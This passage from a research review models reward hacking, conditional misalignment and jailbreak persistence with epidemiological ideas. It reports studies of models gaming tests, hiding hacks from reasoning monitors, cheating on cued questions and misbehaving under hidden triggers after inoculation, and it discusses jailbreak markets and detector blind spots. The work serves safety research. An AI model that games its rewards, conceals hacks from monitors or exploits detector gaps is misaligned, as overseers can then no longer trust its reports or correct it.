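|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
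| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes, but in the airline and credit card systems none of the later ones scored higher than those from the first or second round. This fits the replicator argument, in which the most profitable strategy spreads first and later ones are less profitable. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems, which suggests that the accumulated patches were very hard to satisfy. But the patches had not removed the underlying exploits. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans used the same mechanism in new wording that seemed to comply with the patches.

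Liu and colleagues also compared loopholes from the trained model with loopholes from a search that evolves prompts. They tested both sets against a shared list of patches that grew over five rounds. Closing a loophole from either set took about the same number of separate patches on average, but the trained model's loopholes survived markedly longer. The shared patches also gave less cross-protection against the trained model's strategies. These results are evidence of persistence, but the test did not measure whether any strategy spread because others had disappeared.

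The researchers multiplied the penalties in each scoring system by factors from 0 to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but left recall largely flat. These penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a social media platform suspending an account, and not to the use of a loophole itself. A plan that exploited the rules without causing those outcomes was not penalised, so the result doesn't show that penalties on hacking are ineffective.

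Reducing the variety of the model's attempts had a modest effect. In three systems, recall averaged 0.70 under the standard settings. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, reduced it to 0.57, and raising the temperature increased it to 0.80. Training can't reinforce a loophole that the model never tries, but less varied attempts also make the model less likely to discover good honest strategies.

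### Hacks that earn reward separately

The replicator argument assumes that each attempt uses one strategy. That is reasonable when a test gives only a pass or a fail, but many hacks can work together, and combining them is worthwhile whenever each one adds to the score. In the airline system, one plan by Liu and colleagues' model exploited gaps that nine of the ten historical amendments had closed.

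Suppose a model has several habits, each of which adds a fixed amount $b_k$ to the reward of a response. If the model uses the habits independently, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dq_k}{dt} = b_k\,q_k(1-q_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the share of responses with habit $k$. No other habit appears in the equation. A penalty on one habit reduces its own $b_k$ and leaves the rest to grow at the same rate as before, so the predicted outcome is persistence. These habits resemble strains with a similarity coefficient of 0 in Colijn and Cohen's model, which can infect the same host without competing.

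Baldo and colleagues tested this by training models for clinical counselling and for creative writing, where no program can check the answers. The reward came from a reward model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 responses and may propose a penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to reward too much. A judge model then checks every response against the current list of penalties and deducts 0.5 points for each match.

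In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the reward model was the only source of reward. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty for that opening was added, which began to suppress it. Compared with the control run, which had no penalties, earlier penalties on other habits neither sped up the spread of "Okay" nor slowed it noticeably, as the equation for separate habits predicts. This is only one habit in one pair of runs, but it is direct evidence that an unpenalised habit can persist without being promoted by penalties on other habits.

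Taken together, the penalties also helped. Over the last quarter of training, the counselling model scored 3.84 on an external benchmark with Dynalize and 3.39 without it. In creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0. Baldo and colleagues also tested both final counselling models on new conversations for all 20 habits that Dynalize had penalised. Replies showed an average of more than four of these habits without the penalties and fewer than two with them. The list grew throughout training, so this count includes habits that became noticeable only after earlier penalties took effect. It would miss habits that the proposing model never noticed, but the better benchmark scores make it less likely that such habits largely replaced the penalised ones.

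The most common habits persisted at low rates to the end, so their penalties stayed on the list, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. A habit can survive if it adds more reward than its penalty removes, or if the judge sometimes misses it.

Repairing the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues used the penalties to select about 15,000 pairs of responses, each with one good response and one that showed a penalised habit. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 training examples. When they trained a counselling model with it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Dynalize found mostly different habits than before.

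The new habits may have spread because the old ones no longer increased the reward after the repair. But the retrained reward model may also have had new biases, or the search may have found different habits this time. A separate run with the original reward model and longer conversations found some of the same habits as before, so the list of habits found doesn't change completely from run to run. Measuring the new habits under both reward models would show which had become more common.

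### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer can also penalise what a model writes about a hack instead of the hack itself. Google did this in a small training run, which Cheng quotes from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Silent hacks, which the model carries out without mentioning them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% of all reward hacks at the start to 36.4% at the end.

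Both percentages are shares of hacks, not of attempts, so they could have risen because open hacks became rarer. The other figures make this unlikely. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. If there were still only 11 silent hacks at the end, making up 36.4% of the total, the total would have fallen to about 31. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the total rose by the same percentage, silent hacks increased from about 11 to 46, and open ones decreased from 89 to 80.

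This calculation is approximate because it treats signs of hacking as a measure of actual hacks. The 61% figure does not mean that openly discussed hacks fell by 61%, because it counts terms in the reasoning, and a model can mention a hack in fewer words.

Since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the run without pressure on the reasoning, that pressure probably caused the shift from open to silent hacks. Silent hacks seem to have displaced some open ones in absolute terms, but the two did not need to compete, because the model could carry out the same hack and stop mentioning it. This is closer to amplification in the tuberculosis models, where treatment turns a susceptible infection into a resistant one. Penalising descriptions of a failure can make the failure harder to see without making it less common.

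### Penalty size and detector quality

A penalty on the hack itself can work much better. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on programming problems with visible tests. The model could pass these tests with a general solution or with a shortcut, such as returning the expected answers for the visible examples. Their detector reads the model's internal states while it writes code and scores each attempt from 0 to 1, where a high score indicates a shortcut. The model's reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score multiplied by a penalty weight.

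Without a penalty, shortcuts made up 82% to 91% of passing solutions, depending on the setting, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed honestly. With penalty weights of 2 or 10, shortcuts fell to 1% to 5% of passes, and honest passes rose to 27% to 32% of attempts. The shortcut and honest-pass figures have different denominators, so the next table converts both to rates per 100 attempts. It shows one series of runs in which some training problems had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass, but all test problems had correct tests.

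| Penalty weight | Shortcuts as a share of passes | Shortcuts per 100 attempts | Honest passes per 100 attempts | Failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 36 | 8 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 41 | 10 | 49 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 10 | 23 | 67 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1 | 27 | 72 |

Under the strongest penalty, successful shortcuts fell by about 36 per 100 attempts. Honest passes rose by roughly half that amount, and failures rose by the rest. Some honest passes still failed tests that the model couldn't see, but solutions both honest and correct rose from 6 to 16 per 100 attempts. The penalty therefore promoted honest work more than any other way of passing.

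The replicator argument explains why the weakest penalty failed. A successful shortcut with a detector score of 1 receives a reward of 1 minus the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.5, that reward is 0.5, while an honest attempt receives about 0.3 on average because it succeeds less than a third of the time. At a weight of 1, the shortcut receives nothing, so honest attempts should eventually displace it. When Jiang and colleagues trained for longer at that weight, shortcuts fell to 0% of passes between steps 260 and 360. Longer training at a weight of 0.5 did not solve the problem.

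An imperfect detector needs a larger penalty. Suppose it catches hack $k$ with probability $d_k$ and wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$. If the rewards are $r_k$ for the hack and $r_h$ for honest work, honest work earns more when the penalty $P$ satisfies

$$P > \frac{r_k - r_h}{d_k - f}.$$

In the worked example, hack A gets 0.4 more reward than an honest attempt. A detector that catches 99% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts needs a penalty of just over 0.4 to deter it. One that catches 30% and wrongly flags 5% needs more than 1.6. A detector's performance on the hack it catches least often matters more than its average accuracy. If it flags hack B no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough to deter B, and increasing $P$ may only speed up the move from A to B.

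Jiang and colleagues' comparison of detectors supports this. The alternative detector read the model's internal state when the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully. The two detectors performed about equally well at a penalty weight of 10, but at a weight of 2, shortcuts made up 2.4% of passes with the main detector and 15.5% with the alternative. At a weight of 0.5, the alternative did less badly than the main detector. A large penalty can compensate for some weaknesses in a detector, as the formula suggests.

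A detector that relied on word frequencies failed even at a weight of 10. By step 240, cheating had returned to 46% of passing attempts in training, and this detector gave low scores to nearly all the shortcuts (339 of 344). Jiang and colleagues' main detector, which had no influence on that run, flagged 96% of them. This is the study's closest case to displacement, in which a form of cheating that the penalty misses replaces the form it catches. Confirming this would require a count of the missed form in the unpenalised runs. Another simple detector, which used structural features of the finished code, held cheating to 1.2% over the same number of steps.

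Jiang and colleagues also found gaps in coverage when they left some kinds of shortcut out of a detector's training. The detector still recognised unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on tampering with the tests. A detector trained only on successful shortcuts could also miss failed attempts at the same behaviour. These gaps did not affect the main penalty runs, where the model could not edit the tests and the detector was trained on many kinds of shortcut. The runs therefore show what broad coverage can achieve when the prompt invites shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts.

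Khalifa and colleagues obtained similar results with penalties in their arithmetic game. They used the model that had cheated on 96% of problems, and reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Correct solutions recovered and kept improving. Instructions not to edit the tests suppressed hacking faster, but the stricter version reduced correct solutions to zero. Less hacking doesn't guarantee more correct solutions, because the model may fail instead of cheating.

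The penalties in this experiment covered both ways of cheating, since a simple comparison of files reveals any edit to the test or the target. The game therefore had no unpenalised hack that could replace them. A researcher could use the same game to test displacement directly by penalising only edits to the test file, then comparing how often the model changes the target with how often it does so in an identical run without the penalty.

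Penalising file edits in the arithmetic game also reduced a hack that the penalty didn't cover, on other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of such problems, the models cheated by writing code that returned the answers to the visible tests. Before any of the training, 3% of the solutions that passed those tests used this hack. The figure was 38% after training without a penalty and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On a second set, LeetCodeDataset, the penalty reduced it from 14% to 3%. The two hacks were not competing for attempts in the same training run, so these results don't rule out displacement when hacks do compete. But they show that suppressing one hack can make another less common, because a model may learn a general tendency to cheat as well as particular ways of doing it.

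## Does misbehaviour survive where the training did not reach?

Training corrects a model only on the kinds of prompt it includes. Misbehaviour may survive in other contexts, which act as refuges, much as susceptible bacteria survive in people who don't take the antibiotic.

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more broadly. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

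*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies. All three made models behave well, or nearly so, on standard test questions, but some misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. For the standard test, they asked eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

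### Diluting the bad data

One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. In the system prompt, they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were part of a program.

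| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a small share of harmless chat removed misalignment from the standard answers, while a large share did little to reduce it in GPT-4o under the coding prompt. Averaged over the eight questions, misalignment under that prompt still fell as the share of harmless chat rose, so these results show persistence rather than displacement. On a few questions, however, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. The differences were larger than chance would explain, but their cause is unclear.

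In another experiment, the good and bad examples were much more alike. All were recipes, but the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry. None of the safe recipes involved fish, so the training included no good examples in that context. GPT-4.1, unlike GPT-4o, also gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions.

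### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the model again on good data. Dubiński and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned only on insecure code, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After training on all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. These came mainly from two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

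A model like this would pass a standard safety test while keeping a hidden fault. But the chat examples had also removed nearly all the misbehaviour under the coding prompt, where the rate had probably been at least 25%, judging by the mixtures above. This is strong cross-protection, since training on general chat improved behaviour in a context it hadn't targeted.

Cross-protection was weaker in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Dubiński and colleagues. The models had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. This may be because agentic tasks differ more from chat than ordinary questions with a Python format do.

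### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on the bad data with a prompt that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. With the prompt, the bad answers count as following instructions, so training on them is less likely to make the model malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models.

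Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The inoculated models behaved well without a system prompt, but up to 31% of their answers were misaligned under some of the prompts tested. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also bring the misbehaviour back. These prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

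The researchers also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a hidden persona. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers, written in a distinctive format, that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked to use that format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost zero in nine of ten runs. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

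Later work suggests which prompts act as triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that misbehaviour leaked to prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training task. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which tests a modified form of inoculation, harmless prompts with a matching structure caused the most leakage in all three harmful-advice experiments. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal states before it responded and found that prompts brought back more misbehaviour when they put the model in a state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. Which prompts bring back misbehaviour therefore depends on how the model represents them,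 which makes them hard for a tester to guess.

### What reduced conditional misalignment

Inoculation left less misalignment behind when a model trained on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues prompted models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained models on those answers with the same prompt. They discarded some answers by an arbitrary rule so that a model training on its own answers still had something to learn. The table shows misalignment on the standard questions with the inoculation prompt restored.

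| Model trained | On another model's answers | On its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

For Qwen3-32B, the benefit depended on how unusual the other model's answers were. When a stricter filter selected answers less like Qwen3-32B's own, the rates were 11.5% for the other model's answers and 2.3% for Qwen3-32B's.

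Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt, which was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. The paper also compares the 3.1% with the 18.4% in the table, but the 18.4% comes from a different dataset, which seems to have had much shorter answers. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, whose misalignment was 17.0% with it.

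*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the inoculation prompt during training with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer removes the adapter before deployment, so a user's prompt shouldn't be able to switch it back on. This left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but this did not solve the problem. Every cue tested raised misalignment after the model was trained on risky advice.

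### Comparison with models that had no remedy

If the remedy displaced misbehaviour, a treated model would misbehave more under the cue than a model trained on the same bad data without the remedy. Several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments allow this comparison. In these, the inoculation was a request for insecure code or bad security advice as teaching material, and the test questions also mentioned teaching.

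| Bad data and model | No inoculation | Inoculated, another model's answers | Inoculated, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 | 64.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice, GPT-4.1 | 67.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice, Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The models in the "no inoculation" column also learned from another model's answers. Inoculation greatly reduced misalignment even in the context that still triggered it. The trivia experiments also suggest this for DeepSeek-V3.1, where misalignment under the inoculation prompt ranged from 17.9% to 24.9% after training without inoculation and from 0.2% to 8.7% after training with it. For Qwen3-32B the ranges overlapped, and the rates with and without inoculation were about equal when the training answers were least like the model's own.

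The Hitler persona is the exception. Models trained without inoculation never adopted it under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", while inoculated models nearly always did. This rise above the untreated rate can be explained without assuming that one failure had been holding back another, because training had paired the persona with that prompt and the model learned to produce it in response.

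Inoculation makes the persona more common overall only if the inoculation prompt appears in more than roughly 24% of the conversations that use the distinctive format. If the prompt appears in a share $s$ of those conversations, the untreated model adopts the persona in about $0.31(1-s)$ of them and the inoculated model in about $s$.

### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

Diluting the bad examples can also make a model misbehave more under the training prompt than a model trained without dilution. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the stated scoring of a harmless task, each with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The researchers then replaced 80% of the bad examples with the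 untrained model's answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although the model had seen only 194 bad examples. Under the assistant prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

A simpler experiment with handwritten digits makes the mechanism easier to see. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. The network could explain the false labels by the shape of the digits or by the patch. It relied largely on shape, and called 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 a 7 even without the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch removed this error, but another one grew:

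| Images added | 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correct images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

This is displacement with a proper control, since all three networks trained for the same number of steps. It also resembles competitive release, because the network could fit the false labels using either shape or the patch, and it switched to the patch when the clean images ruled out shape. The bad examples have to stay in the training data for this to happen, since without them there would be no false labels to fit.

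Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a regression model. Suppose there are $n_p$ bad examples that all contain the trigger and $n_c$ clean examples that don't. Let $q$ measure how similar the clean tasks are to the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. On ordinary chat prompts that contain the trigger, the model shows a fraction

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

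of the bad behaviour. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Because the trigger is usually a small part of the prompt, $c$ is much larger than $a$. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with 5,000 bad examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data. It rises to 63% with 5,000 clean examples of the same task and to 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated ($q = 0$), it stays at 3% however much the developer adds.

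An experiment with number lists gave a similar curve. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no words, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered him in German 72% of the time.

The type of clean data also affected misalignment, as the formula predicts. When the clean examples in the reward-hacking experiment came from a general set of instructions, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 9.7% instead of 15.7%. When they were maths problems, it was 6.0%, no higher than with bad examples alone.

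Dilution doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on risky financial advice, which caused misalignment on its own. Mixing in general instructions removed the misalignment from ordinary prompts. On prompts with the trigger, misalignment stayed at about its old rate or rose slightly, so it mostly persisted. The large increases occurred where the bad data alone had taught the model little of the behaviour being tested.

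### Refuge or resistance

A behaviour that survives in an untreated context may still be easy to remove. Giving an untreated patient the drug would clear susceptible bacteria but not resistant ones. The equivalent test for a model is to train good behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger. If the misbehaviour disappears about as easily as it did elsewhere, the context was only a refuge. If it continues despite plenty of this training, it is resistant. Other copies of the model should get the same amount of training on prompts without the trigger, to show whether including the trigger made the difference.

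Dubiński and colleagues didn't run this test, because the good examples in their later training were general chat. The closest experiment is by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it. They then trained the models on 1,000 new questions with such cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The table shows how often a cue made a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to.

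| Stage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on cued questions | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After the researchers' own method instead | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The method uses reinforcement learning and starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer, so that the model learns to recover. Both treatments brought cheating well below the original model's rate, which suggests that cheating persists where training hasn't reached it, rather than because it resists training. But the experiment is only a partial test. The cheating wasn't left over from an earlier round of suppression, and the cues in training and testing came from the same four families, so a less familiar cue might still have triggered it.

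He and colleagues also checked whether the cheating returned. When they trained the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, its cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, still less than half the original model's. These examples contained no cheating, so some of the tendency had evidently survived the fine-tuning. The rate for the model trained with their own method rose only from 2.0% to 4.1%. Training on 2,000 cheating examples raised the rates more, to 35.5% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 21.8% for the one trained with their method.

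One failed run suggests that training may not need to include the trigger to reduce cheating. After standard reinforcement learning on the cued questions, Qwen3-4B cheated 74.8% of the time. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then reduced this to 5.2%. The failed run had also damaged the model's accuracy on questions without cues, so it may not be typical.

A fuller test could use Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models, which were trained on diluted insecure code and misbehave mainly under coding prompts. A researcher could train some copies on good answers to those prompts and others on the same number of ordinary chats. Testing both groups with unfamiliar coding prompts would show whether the misbehaviour had gone or persisted under a narrower range of prompts.

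## Do jailbreaks that survive a patch replace the blocked ones?

Jailbreaks spread because people share them on forums and chat servers. Some can also copy themselves between agents, which the next section covers. When a provider patches a model against one family of jailbreaks, those that still work replace the blocked ones only if enough of the people who used that family switch to them. Those people may instead give up or try the blocked jailbreak on another provider's model.

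No known dataset shows that a surviving family of jailbreaks became more common because a patch blocked another, but researchers have measured some of the factors that affect how likely this is.

### The threshold for jailbreaks

In the drug model, the resistant strain takes over once the treated share of hosts exceeds $c/e$. A patch changes models rather than users, so deployed models take the place of hosts here. Four quantities matter:

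- $f$ is the share of jailbreak use that takes place on patched models.
- $e$ is the fraction by which the patch reduces the blocked jailbreak's success.
- $c$ is how much less useful the surviving jailbreak is than the blocked one on an unpatched model, for instance because the answers are worse.
- $x$ is the patch's cross-protection, the fraction by which it also reduces the surviving jailbreak's success.

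Suppose people pass on a jailbreak in proportion to how often it works and how good the answers are. The surviving jailbreak then spreads faster than the blocked one when

$$(1-c)(1-xf) > 1-ef, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f > \frac{c}{e - x(1-c)},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Without cross-protection, this is the old threshold $c/e$.

Suppose, for illustration, that a patch reduces the blocked jailbreak's success by 90%, and that the surviving jailbreak is 10% less useful than the blocked one on unpatched models. Without cross-protection, meaning the patch doesn't affect the survivor, the survivor is the better jailbreak once patched models account for more than 11% of use. That threshold rises to 22% if the patch also halves the survivor's success, and to 56% if the patch reduces it by 80%. If the reduction is more than about 89%, the blocked jailbreak remains the better one even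 when every model has the patch.

The formula shows only which jailbreak spreads faster. A patch increases the total use of the surviving jailbreak only if it competes with the blocked one, meaning that people who rely on one don't bother with the other. Someone who keeps a list of ten jailbreaks and tries them all will use the other nine about as much after a patch blocks one as before.

Nobody seems to have measured $f$. A provider can usually patch a hosted model for all its users at once, so $f$ is roughly that provider's share of all jailbreak use. It could be large for a popular chatbot and small for a minor one.

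### Records of jailbreaks over time

The main public record of how jailbreaks change, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), contains 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. About 3,000 are simulated uses of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers drew ten uses for each day. On average, they favoured prompts with many net votes half the time, as a novice might, and prompts whose votes were rising fastest the other half.

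Different prompts dominated the sample at different times, but this may not mean that some replaced others. The sample always contains ten uses a day, so one prompt can gain only if others lose, and the data can show changes in share but not an absolute rise in use. A prompt's share could fall because a provider had blocked it or because visitors had found something newer.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines more than two million real conversations. To track changes over time, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of nearly a million dated conversations. The toxicity of the models' responses dropped in June 2023 and stayed lower, while the toxicity and complexity of users' messages hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

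If users had found a working substitute for every jailbreak that the updates blocked, toxic responses should have returned to their old level. They didn't, although they rose in the last month by an amount the researchers consider too small to matter. This is only weak evidence against complete replacement, because toxicity is a poor measure of jailbreaking. Measuring it can pick up crude jokes and miss polite instructions for making a weapon. The researchers also didn't sort jailbreaks into families, so one family could have grown while the total fell.

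*PrompTrend* (2025), a more recent study, traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to the chat platform Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time, and the rates were lower still for Reddit (2.1%) and the code-sharing site GitHub (1.3%). Most jailbreaks in circulation may therefore be poor substitutes for one that a provider has just blocked, although a single good one could be enough if it spreads.

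Providers could answer this question with their own records, which privacy restrictions keep from outside researchers. A provider could apply a patch to a random half of its accounts for a few weeks and count how many accounts in each half use each family of jailbreaks that survives the patch. If a family became more common in the patched half than in the other, the patch would be the likely cause. Users in the two halves might share jailbreaks, which would make the patch's effect look smaller than it is. The provider would also have to leave a known jailbreak open for half its users, which it might reasonably refuse to do for dangerous requests.

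### Unpatched models and the effort of finding another jailbreak

How quickly users can replace a blocked jailbreak depends on how hard the next one is to find. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But for requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier.

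The differences between providers are also large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says breaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. The speaker attributes this gap more to the providers' effort and investment than to the models' capability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports a test of four models under identical conditions in July 2026. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

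A model that resists jailbreaks in one test may still have some that the testers didn't find. Earlier the same month, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a UK agency had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that gave access to its dangerous hacking skills. The results may have differed because OpenAI patched those jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test, or because the two teams had different skills, time or methods.

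These gaps between models matter for displacement because a person whose jailbreak stops working on a well-defended model can take it to a less defended one instead of finding a new jailbreak. The less defended model is then a refuge, and use of the blocked jailbreak may move there instead of being replaced by another family. Models with downloadable weights are a more extreme refuge, since users can remove the safeguards and need no jailbreak.

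The speed of patching also matters. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches its model every 24 hours. Someone who found a universal jailbreak might get answers to only a few questions before the next patch removed it. Patching this fast also leaves less time for a jailbreak to spread. To test the patching, the paper proposes making many edited versions of a jailbreak that a red-teamer has found and giving each version to a different red-teamer. The share of versions that still worked after the patch would give a direct estimate of cross-protection, at least between closely related jailbreaks.

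Evaluators may soon record such quantities more consistently. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad it is and how easy it is to use.

### Lost answer quality

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may still produce bad answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions whose answers are easy to check. In most of their tests, they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless maths or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

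$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions the model answered. A model that normally gets 90% right but gets 45% right when jailbroken has lost half its accuracy, a tax of 50%. Among the eight types of jailbreak tested, some had a tax of up to 92% on maths and others had almost none, even when they were about equally good at getting past refusals.

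Those figures come mainly from older models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for the smallest, Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. More capable models seem to lose less partly because they handle encoded requests better. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on difficult science questions compared with 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, the average loss was 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6.

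The cost in the threshold formula is not the tax itself, because the surviving jailbreak competes with the blocked one and not with an ordinary question. If the two jailbreaks have taxes $t_{\text{surv}}$ and $t_{\text{block}}$, the relative cost is

$$c = 1 - \frac{1-t_{\text{surv}}}{1-t_{\text{block}}}.$$

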